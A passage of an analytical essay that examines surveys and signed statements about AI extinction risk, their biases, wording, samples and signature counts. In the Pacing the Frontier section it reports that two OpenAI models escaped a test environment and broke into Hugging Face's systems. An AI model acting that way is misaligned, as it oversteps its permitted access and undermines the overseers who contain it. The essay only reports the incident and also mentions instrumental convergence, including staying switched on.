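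We can put rough limits on how much the most committed people on each side affect the results. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% said "a great deal". That group should include nearly all the safety specialists. Even if everyone in it gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the remaining respondents would have done so too.

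Other researchers refuse because they dislike where such surveys lead. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining their decision. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences such as campaigns to slow AI down. From this very thin evidence, AI Impacts guesses that opinion might explain around 10% of refusals. If all those people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share would again be 53%. It falls just below half only if both extreme cases hold at once.

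The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", at most discussing it a few times, the median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for everyone. Strong concern about AI risk cannot explain why these people spent 15 minutes on the survey. There could still be a milder bias if researchers who find the future of AI interesting are both slightly more worried and slightly more likely to respond. The result also gives critics a different argument, because a median of 5% among people who have hardly thought about the question suggests that many of them use the number to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

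The most direct check is to go back to non-respondents and persuade them to answer. Müller and Bostrom tried this after a speaker at a conference in their sample refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". They pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents by personal email, and three replied. Those three gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three answers are weak evidence, and the other 25 still hadn't replied. The check also concerned dates, so it doesn't show how non-respondents see the risk of extinction.

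### What the wording asks people to imagine

Dietterich mainly complained that many questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents have to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, so someone who doubts it ever will can still give a high figure on the long-run question. But the extinction questions don't require that assumption, and their medians were also 5% or 10%, so the assumption doesn't seem to produce the figure.

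A survey's wording can also influence the answers people give. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024), a review of how AI researchers use surveys, notes that respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, that earlier questions influence later answers, and that many people settle for an answer that is good enough to move on. In the label "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", the example may become an anchor, a starting point that pulls answers towards it. Mentioning extinction might raise the answers by making disaster easier to imagine, or lower them by leading respondents to leave out less extreme outcomes, such as a lasting dictatorship. It is impossible to tell from the answers which of these happens, because everyone who answers the long-run question sees the same example.

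The effect of question order is easier to check, because a randomly chosen half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks first. If the two halves' answers differed by more than chance would produce, the difference would measure how much the earlier questions affected later answers.

The extinction questions also cover permanent disempowerment, so researchers who disagree widely about extinction can give the same answer. Suppose one researcher sees a 0.1% chance that AI kills everyone and a 4.9% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Another sees a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of disempowerment without extinction. Both answer 5%, though their estimates of extinction differ by a factor of fifty. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to cover every scenario that amounts to the end of humanity. It admits that literal extinction may account for only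 a small part of the total, since AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues.

AI Impacts defends its survey by pointing out that four different questions gave similar medians, which makes it unlikely that the phrasing of any one question produced the result. But all four allow for outcomes other than extinction, so their agreement doesn't show how people would answer a question on extinction alone. It also doesn't answer van Erven's objection that the survey doesn't specify how AI would cause the disaster or what the AI could do. The loss-of-control version gives a general cause, but respondents still have to imagine the rest, and two people who give the same number may have very different events in mind.

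Some critics attribute the choice of questions to funding. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has received money from several supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on the dangers of AI. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias only to reintroduce it. The team also registered its analysis plan for 2023 in advance, and outsiders can check the figures against the published answers. None of this shows that a team with different funders would have chosen the same questions. Van Erven worries that even an honestly reported survey can direct attention to one risk over others.

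### Answers given as "1 in X"

More fundamentally, people may be unable to express a small probability at all. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute about an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2023. To compare the public's views with the results of its forecasting tournament on existential risks, the institute asked 912 college graduates for their estimates. The median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

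The researchers then surveyed the same pool of people again in a different format. They first showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked respondents to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

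The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show that the lower figures are closer to what people believe. In a follow-up, Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have just meant "extremely unlikely". People may use percentages in the same way. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

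Reference points can be shown to improve an estimate only when the true answer is known. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the correct answer at around 1 in 50,000. There is no comparable figure for extinction, so we can't tell whether the examples in his experiment corrected people's estimates or distorted them.

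If a similar effect applies to AI researchers, the 5% could largely be a result of asking for percentages. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this in the AI Impacts FAQ. The people in the experiment were members of the public, while ESPAI's respondents have quantitative training. She knows of only one case of the effect. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents answered 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant a tiny fraction. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have more practice with small probabilities, give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

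The difference between the two groups is her best point. Her argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because Karger's respondents did not start at 0% or 1%. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5%, the same as ESPAI's figure, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. The higher estimates from people who have thought a lot about the risk are also ambiguous, since some may have done so because they were already worried. A proper test would be to give half of a sample of AI researchers the usual question and the other half the "1 in X" version. In September 2024 Karger said that his team had not yet tried the format on experts or superforecasters.

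### What the 5% can support

In 2023, more than 1,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That number holds whatever the non-respondents believe. No one has tested whether asking for percentages changes AI researchers' answers, but the effect would have to be very large and very widespread for so many of them to have actually been dismissing the risk. The survey is therefore strong evidence against the claim that people who understand AI do not take the risk seriously.

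The evidence less firmly supports the statement that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The statement is reasonable because the known biases are small and partly cancel out, but the margin above half is only eight percentage points, and nobody has measured the bias that would matter most. According to Grace and colleagues, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2% in the 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, in which about 20% of those invited took part. Someone who knew only that survey would think AI researchers were less than half as worried.

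The 5% is a weak measure of the danger itself. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to using any such estimate to set government priorities, and Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully before answering. Grace does not claim that they did. She treats the figures as rough estimates and thinks the right response will often be more dedicated research, not action based on the exact numbers. Dietterich, who refused to fill in her survey, also wants funding for researchers to assess each risk and benefit carefully.

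## Comparing other groups of researchers and forecasters

ESPAI's 5% comes from one population. Other teams have surveyed linguists, forecasters, engineers and people who work full-time on AI safety, whose typical probabilities for the worst outcomes range from 0.38% to 25%. Some of that spread is disagreement, and the rest comes from differences in how the teams found respondents and which scenarios they asked about.

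*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent survey, from University College London (UCL). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a much smaller group about their familiarity with safety research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed researchers one at a time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

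| Population | Date | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2019 | – | about 20% | Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | Median 2% |
| Computational linguists | 2022 | – | – | Whether an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war is plausible | 36% agreed |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | – | – | Chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
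| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | – | – | The same | Median 0.38% |
| Authors of AI papers posted online (UCL) | June–July 2024 | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered this question | 4.3% (7.6% began) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Mostly academics in machine learning (Field) | Published 2025 | 111 | 10% | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
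| Researchers at frontier labs, universities and elsewhere (Field and colleagues) | August–September 2025 | 25 | 14% | Interviews about AI that automates AI research | 20 of 25 named it among the most severe and urgent risks |
| International AI experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Late 2025 | 272 | – | Chance of catastrophe within five years, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| AI safety leaders at a summit | February 2026 | 59 | – | Chance of an existential catastrophe | Median 25% |

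A dash means that no reliable figure is available.

### Similar questions, different people

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median estimate was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both groups answered the same question, so wording can't explain the gap. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for "roughly a 3% chance" and attribute it to the tournament's forecasters in general, so a reader who knows only their summary would miss the disagreement.

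It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. The AI experts knew more about the technology, but people who choose to spend time on the dangers of AI are more likely to have already considered them serious.

That kind of self-selection can be very strong. At the Harvard event described earlier, the audience's median answer before anyone spoke was in the 40–60% band, roughly ten times ESPAI's figure for a similar question. Suppose a city has 10,000 people interested in technology, of whom 400 would put the risk at 50% and the other 9,600 would put it at 5%. If an evening event about AI risk attracts 20% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, the audience will have 80 worried people and 48 others. Its median answer will be 50%, compared with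 5% among all 10,000. This gap can arise even when everyone answers honestly and the organisers do nothing wrong, because worried people are more likely to attend.

The 59 safety leaders are also a selected group. They attended a summit on existential security in February 2026 and agreed to let the organisers share their answers. One critic complained that organisers of such polls invite people partly for their outlook, give them memos by central figures in the same circle and present the results as the view of the field's leaders. The median of 25% is useful evidence of what prominent people in AI safety think, but it can't show that AI researchers in general have become more worried since 2023, when ESPAI's median was 5%. The leaders' median was well below the Harvard audience's, so working on the problem professionally doesn't seem to push people towards the very highest estimates.

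Selection doesn't account for every difference. In 2019, researchers from the same two conferences that ESPAI had used gave a median of 2%, while the ESPAI rounds before and after both gave 5%. It's more likely that small differences between the surveys moved the middle respondent from one common answer to another than that concern fell by more than half and then recovered.

### What counts as a catastrophe

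The Delphi study produced some of the most alarming figures in the table. In its "business-as-usual" scenario, where organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, the 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030. Of the five risks they rated most severe, they gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons.

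"Catastrophic" was the top level of a five-point scale. An outcome reached it if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. Both human extinction and an AI-driven financial crash that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count. An expert could therefore give 20% to a catastrophic outcome within five years and 0.1% to extinction at any time without contradicting themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, since a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

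The 24 risks also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would plausibly count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating 18 of the risks as independent, each with exactly a 10% chance, would therefore wrongly imply that the experts put the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 at about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The figures are also means, not medians, and Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level for comparing the risks. Small changes to the scale could move some of the risks across that level.

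The study is more useful for ranking risks and for showing how much the experts thought precautions would help. When they imagined "pragmatic mitigations", the number of risks to which they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Only some of these have much to do with existential risk.

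The question put to the linguists didn't include a probability. Someone who thinks an event has a 1% chance may call it plausible, as may someone who thinks it has a 40% chance. We therefore can't tell whether the 36% who agreed in 2022 thought a catastrophe was more or less likely than ESPAI's respondents did. The headline of Improve the News' *Survey* went further and reported that 36% of researchers "fear" such a catastrophe, but a person can find an event plausible without fearing it much.

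*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports on a survey of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of continued AI leadership. Because each person's risk estimate is compared with their own tolerance, someone who sees a 2% risk and would tolerate 1% is in the majority, while someone who sees a 20% risk and would tolerate 25% is not. The result is therefore good evidence of whether these professionals find the present course acceptable, but weak evidence of how large they think the danger is. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey.

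### The University College London survey

The UCL survey is the main evidence for the claim that AI researchers don't worry about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 researchers whose papers in four AI-related fields were posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and did not pay respondents. This population is broader than ESPAI's because it includes scientists who only use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. About three-quarters of those who replied said their jobs mostly involved AI.

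The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who began the survey. Of those invited, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 completed surveys with recorded consent (4.3%). The 4.3% rate is the most relevant to the results, and it is less than a third of ESPAI's.

Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team tried software that proved unhelpful, then sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%, or about 126 people. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

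The ranking depends partly on how the team drew its categories. "Alignment and control", which covers worries about keeping AI in line with human values, was a separate category with 4.0% of the answers. Losing control of AI is the main route to catastrophe in the arguments that ESPAI presents to its respondents, so someone else might have combined the two categories. Together they cover between 4.0% and 7.4% of the answers, because one answer could belong to both. At the top of that range they would rank fourth, just ahead of jobs. Adding disempowerment, unspecified fears about safety and worries about superintelligent or sentient systems would raise the maximum to 12%, although some of those answers had little to do with catastrophe. For example, one respondent in the last category wrote only that AGI (artificial general intelligence) was the most interesting worry.

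Combining categories also raises the share of answers about how people use AI. Nearly 25% mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one groups the answers, far more researchers mentioned people misusing AI than AI destroying humanity.

The low response rate can't easily overturn this result. If 20% of the invited authors would have named existential risk, they would have to have been only about one-seventh as likely to respond as everyone else for their share among respondents to be 3.4%. There is no evidence of such a large difference, and worried people may instead be keener to fill in a survey about AI. O’Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection but don't estimate its effect.

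### How 5% and 3% can both be right

Karanam, who did most of the coding, wrote an article about the results titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered that the survey "suggests not". The open-ended question doesn't support that conclusion. Only 4.0% of the answers mentioned privacy and 4.5% mentioned bias, but that doesn't mean AI researchers are unconcerned about either. The same survey also asked respondents to choose from a list of possible harms. Disinformation was among the three that researchers chose most often, yet only 8.8% of the open-ended answers mentioned false or misleading content.

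A question about people's greatest worry records only their first choices. If 100 people all put the chance of extinction at 20% but considered it their second-greatest worry, none of them would name it. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% might name it because nothing else on the list would be as bad.

A researcher who works on language models might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually lead to human extinction or something similar. She might also have watched false videos spread during an election and expect more next year. She would answer "5%" to ESPAI's question about probability and "misinformation" to UCL's question about what worries her most. These answers are consistent because the first question is about how likely an event is and the second is about which concern comes first.

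In 2023, 58% of ESPAI's respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the two surveys describe roughly the same profession, more than half of all researchers would give such an outcome at least a 5% chance but name some other worry first, even if the 58% included everyone in UCL's existential risk category. This calculation is rough because the two populations differ, but ESPAI's own respondents also ranked AI with wrongly set goals only seventh among eleven scenarios for "extreme concern".

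Prompting also affects the answers. ESPAI, as AI Impacts points out, showed outcomes like extinction to everyone who finished it, while UCL's blank text box mentioned no particular harm. ESPAI therefore comes closer to measuring belief, and UCL to measuring salience.

The two results are therefore compatible, but a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average, more than almost anything else on UCL's list could cause. Someone who meant the 5% literally and ranked worries by expected deaths would put extinction first. Few researchers do. One possible reason is that people tend to worry about what is close and visible, and ESPAI's main question has no deadline. Some of UCL's respondents may have thought the question was about AI as it was in 2024. Others may have so little confidence in their 5% that it doesn't affect what they worry about, which is how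 critics of ESPAI have long interpreted it.

The two surveys can't distinguish between these explanations because they had different respondents. ESPAI's anonymised answers could help, since some respondents both rated the scenarios and gave a probability. If people who answered 20% were no more likely to choose "extreme concern" than people who answered 1%, the probabilities would seem to be a poor measure of concern.

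O'Donovan and colleagues read the results more broadly, as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology and not as a potential superintelligence. This fits less well with other answers in the survey, in which 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey gave no definition of AGI and no date, so respondents may have pictured different things. Still, their answers about AGI were related to their worries. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who did not think it inevitable were about five times as likely to worry about hype.

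UCL's respondents were optimistic overall. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were greater or about equal. Optimistic researchers may still be concerned about the risks. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group (41%) perceived both high risks and high benefits, while 21% were simply positive.

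### Agreement from people who don't know the arguments

Far more people agree that catastrophic risk deserves attention than name it as their greatest worry. Field asked respondents to rate nine statements, and 77% (78% in the paper's abstract) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

The statement doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe is, how much concern is appropriate or whether anyone should change what they are working on. Although 77% of respondents agreed with it, 43% agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Similarly, at least 19% agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These people may think that a few specialists should look into the problem while others worry less. A headline that 77% of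 experts are worried about catastrophe would include all of them.

A similar caution applies to a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Few people would oppose an "acceptable" balance, and 76% of the members also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

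Field was mainly interested in whether experts know the arguments about risk that they accept or reject. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results contradict this. They show that 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, while the other 37% knew at least a little about it. Most of the sample was therefore still unfamiliar with a central argument. A third had either never heard of the alignment problem itself or had only heard of it.

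Researchers can know an idea without knowing its name. ESPAI's respondents read Stuart Russell's version of the argument in plain words, without any such term, and most took it seriously. Some unfamiliarity also just reflects specialisation. Field's respondents had trouble with machine learning terms too, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool for modelling how variables depend on one another.

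Respondents who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned, and Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risk should start by explaining those concepts. This assumes that ignorance causes the lack of concern, but people who already find the risk worrying may be more likely to read about it than people who find it silly. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety, so they already knew the terms and took the risk seriously. They disagreed strongly that the risks were overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

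Those averages come from very few people. The published shares of each profession are possible with 86 respondents but not with 111, so some people probably skipped the question about their job. If 86 answered it, eight were safety researchers. Every average for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of the eight rated the statements. Because there were so few of them, they had little influence on the 77%. Even if all seven agreed with the statement, about 75% of the other respondents did too.

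### Frontier labs and universities

Most surveys divide respondents into academia and industry and find little difference between them. In ESPAI the median was the same for both, and Karanam found that in UCL's data, similar shares of both groups named existential risk. But "industry" is a broad category that includes both people training the most capable models at OpenAI or Anthropic and people predicting demand for a supermarket chain.

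Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, of whom seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The interviews covered the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI develops better AI, which develops still better AI, until the process no longer needs people. Lab researchers and academics both accepted that AI might improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. One possible reason is that lab researchers see unreleased models and the work those models already do. Another is that people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to take jobs at companies trying to build it. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations because the interviewees had already chosen their employers.

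Twenty of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This does not mean that 80% of AI researchers would say the same, because the recruitment methods all led to people who think the subject is worth their time. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal connections and recommendations. To widen the range of views, they asked participants to suggest others who might disagree with them, but 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

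The interviewees also used "risk" to mean more than extinction. They most often raised AI progress speeding up out of public view and the concentration of power, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to keep the most capable coding or research systems to themselves. Twenty-five interviews are better evidence of why people hold a view than of how many hold it. They can also show that researchers at the frontier labs differ from their colleagues elsewhere, which is lost in a large survey that groups them all under "industry".

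### Slowing or stopping development

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The original survey could not be traced, so its sample, response rate and wording are unknown.

"Slowing or stopping" AI development combines two positions. If 48% of respondents wanted a modest delay and 4% wanted to end development, "more than half" would favour slowing or stopping it. A question might also ask whether respondents would support a slowdown if every country agreed to it, which is much easier to accept than one country slowing down alone.

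Earlier results show how much researchers' answers depend on the wording of the question. In UCL's 2024 survey, as Tech Brew (2025) reported, four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should. The four in ten could include people who were happy with the current pace. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The figures of 35%, 40% and "more than half" should not be read as a rising trend, because they come from three different questions put to three different samples.

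Views on how soon to build AGI seem to be connected with views on whether people can control AI. Field asked respondents when people should build AGI and whether they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing, averaging 3.4 out of 5, while those who wanted it never to be built mostly disagreed, averaging 1.8. Field describes two broad outlooks, one that treats AI as a tool people can control and another that treats it as an agent they may not be able to control. Two researchers who expect equally capable systems on the same date can therefore disagree about slowing down because only one of them believes people could turn the systems off.

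## Counting signatures and public warnings

A survey records whatever answer a person gives. A signed statement offers only one answer, and the list of names looks the same whether the people missing from it disagreed, wanted something stronger or never heard of it. Five steps help to make sense of a signature count:

1. Quote the words that commit the signer to something, leaving aside the introduction and the press release.
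2. Find out who wrote the text, whom they asked to sign and how they checked the names.
3. Sort the signers by profession and employer.
4. Choose a denominator, meaning the number of people who could have signed.
5. Ask what signing cost people, or what they stood to gain.

### What the signers agreed to

Four statements published between March 2023 and July 2026 show how much the wording varies. The earliest, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter never mentions extinction. The closest it comes is a question about whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", just after questions about propaganda and lost jobs. Someone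 could sign out of concern about any of these.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) is the only one of the four whose signed text mentions extinction. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside others such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not commit to a probability, a date or a policy. Someone who puts the risk at 50% can sign, but so can someone who puts it at 0.1%, since even that chance of everyone dying is worth a lot of effort to prevent. The signers compared the risks only as priorities, but the headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the size of the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

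The strongest demand came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at almost every mental task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Extinction appears only in a note above the statement, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with economic obsolescence. The word "prohibition" can also be read in different ways. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

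*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Clark reprints the full text in *Import AI 467*. The signers warn that AI that automates AI research could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not mention extinction or ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

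| Statement | Extinction named? | What the signers ask for | Main signers | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Members of the public, executives, professors | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes | That the risk be a global priority | AI scientists and public figures | Hundreds |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Only in the introductory note | A conditional prohibition | Members of the public, scientists, politicians, celebrities | 71,390 or 134,015 |
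| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | No | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,324 by 2 August 2026 |

The four totals don't form a single trend because they count support for different demands: a pause, a priority, a prohibition and a request for tools. Nor did the demands grow steadily stronger.

### Who wrote the texts and who signed them

The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else first saw it when asked to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter leaked before its planned release, and pranksters added names of people who had not signed. The institute then improved its checks, but it vouched only for the names at the top of the list of 31,810.

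By the end of March 2023, the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signers. These figures don't show how many signers were AI researchers, because a professor may teach any subject and a chief executive may run any company. The famous signers also didn't all have the same interests. Hendrix (2023) listed Bengio and Russell alongside Elon Musk, who funded and advised the institute.

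The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signers by email or personal contact and labelled each one an AI scientist or an "other notable figure". More than half of the first 50 people on its page are labelled AI scientists. The labels don't separate independent experts from people with a stake in the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is listed as an AI scientist, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is listed as an "other notable figure". Going by their stated affiliations, 20 of the 50 worked for companies developing AI, and 12 of those are labelled AI scientists.

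The 2025 statement had a much wider range of signatories, including the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Their range is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses political lines among public figures, but weak evidence of what specialists think. One version of the statement's site gives a total of 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while another of the institute's web pages gives 134,015.

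Many people signed more than one text, so adding the totals would count them more than once. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed the extinction statement in 2023 as professors at Berkeley, and *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 as vice presidents at Meta and Google. Comparing signatories by employer would make concern appear to spread from universities to companies, when these two signatories had moved from one to the other.

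### Signatures as a share of lab staff

*Pacing the Frontier* is the only one of the four whose signers could plausibly be counted as a share of a known group, because they are employees of a small number of companies. The number of signers kept changing, so any single total, such as 1,171, is accurate only for the time it was recorded. The list had 1,134 names on launch day, 1,273 two days later according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August.

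Of the signers on the launch-day list, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Palazzolo's *OpenAI* puts OpenAI's headcount at roughly 4,500 in July 2026. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts Anthropic's at roughly 5,000 in June, though the site is obscure.

| Company | Signers on 28 July 2026 | Estimated employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,000 | 10.7% |
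| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 | 7.3% |
| Both | 863 | 9,500 | 9.1% |

OpenAI's share could be much lower. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* estimates 10,021 employees in June 2026, which would make the share 3.3%. That estimate may be unreliable, since Revelio classes the employer as a financial services company. But Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of the year, so a headcount even a few months old may be too low.

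A company-wide share would be close to meaningless for Google and Meta, because most of their employees have nothing to do with frontier models. The other two companies have a milder version of this problem. Anthropic's signers include a recruiter and an account executive as well as its chief executive, and many signers gave no job title. If 2,000 of Anthropic's 5,000 employees did technical work and 480 of its 533 signers were among them, 24% of the technical staff who build its models would have signed, more than double the company-wide share.

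Even with an exact denominator, the 9% would not be equivalent to a vote result. In a vote, everyone eligible gets a ballot and can mark it "no", but nobody could sign against *Pacing the Frontier*. At least 190 people joined the list in its first five days. They had not yet signed on 28 July, and it's unlikely that all of them were opposed before they signed.

The 70 comments left on launch day show that signers who agreed on the same request disagreed about how much danger they were in. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.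 His colleague Leo Gao thought survival depended on slowing the race. The comments can't show how common each view is, since only 6% of signers left one.

People who decline to sign also vary in their views. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter in March 2023 that he had not signed the pause letter because he disagreed with its premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in Time that he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. A tally that counted non-signers as unworried would be wrong about Yudkowsky. Meta's leaders also did not sign the extinction statement in May 2023. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but his signature doesn't show that LeCun had changed his mind.

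### What signing costs

A signature is better evidence of a sincere view when the signer has something to lose by giving it. The Center for AI Safety presented its 2023 statement as a way to overcome the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe risks. Each person who signs makes it easier for a colleague to do the same, so later signatures tend to be weaker evidence.

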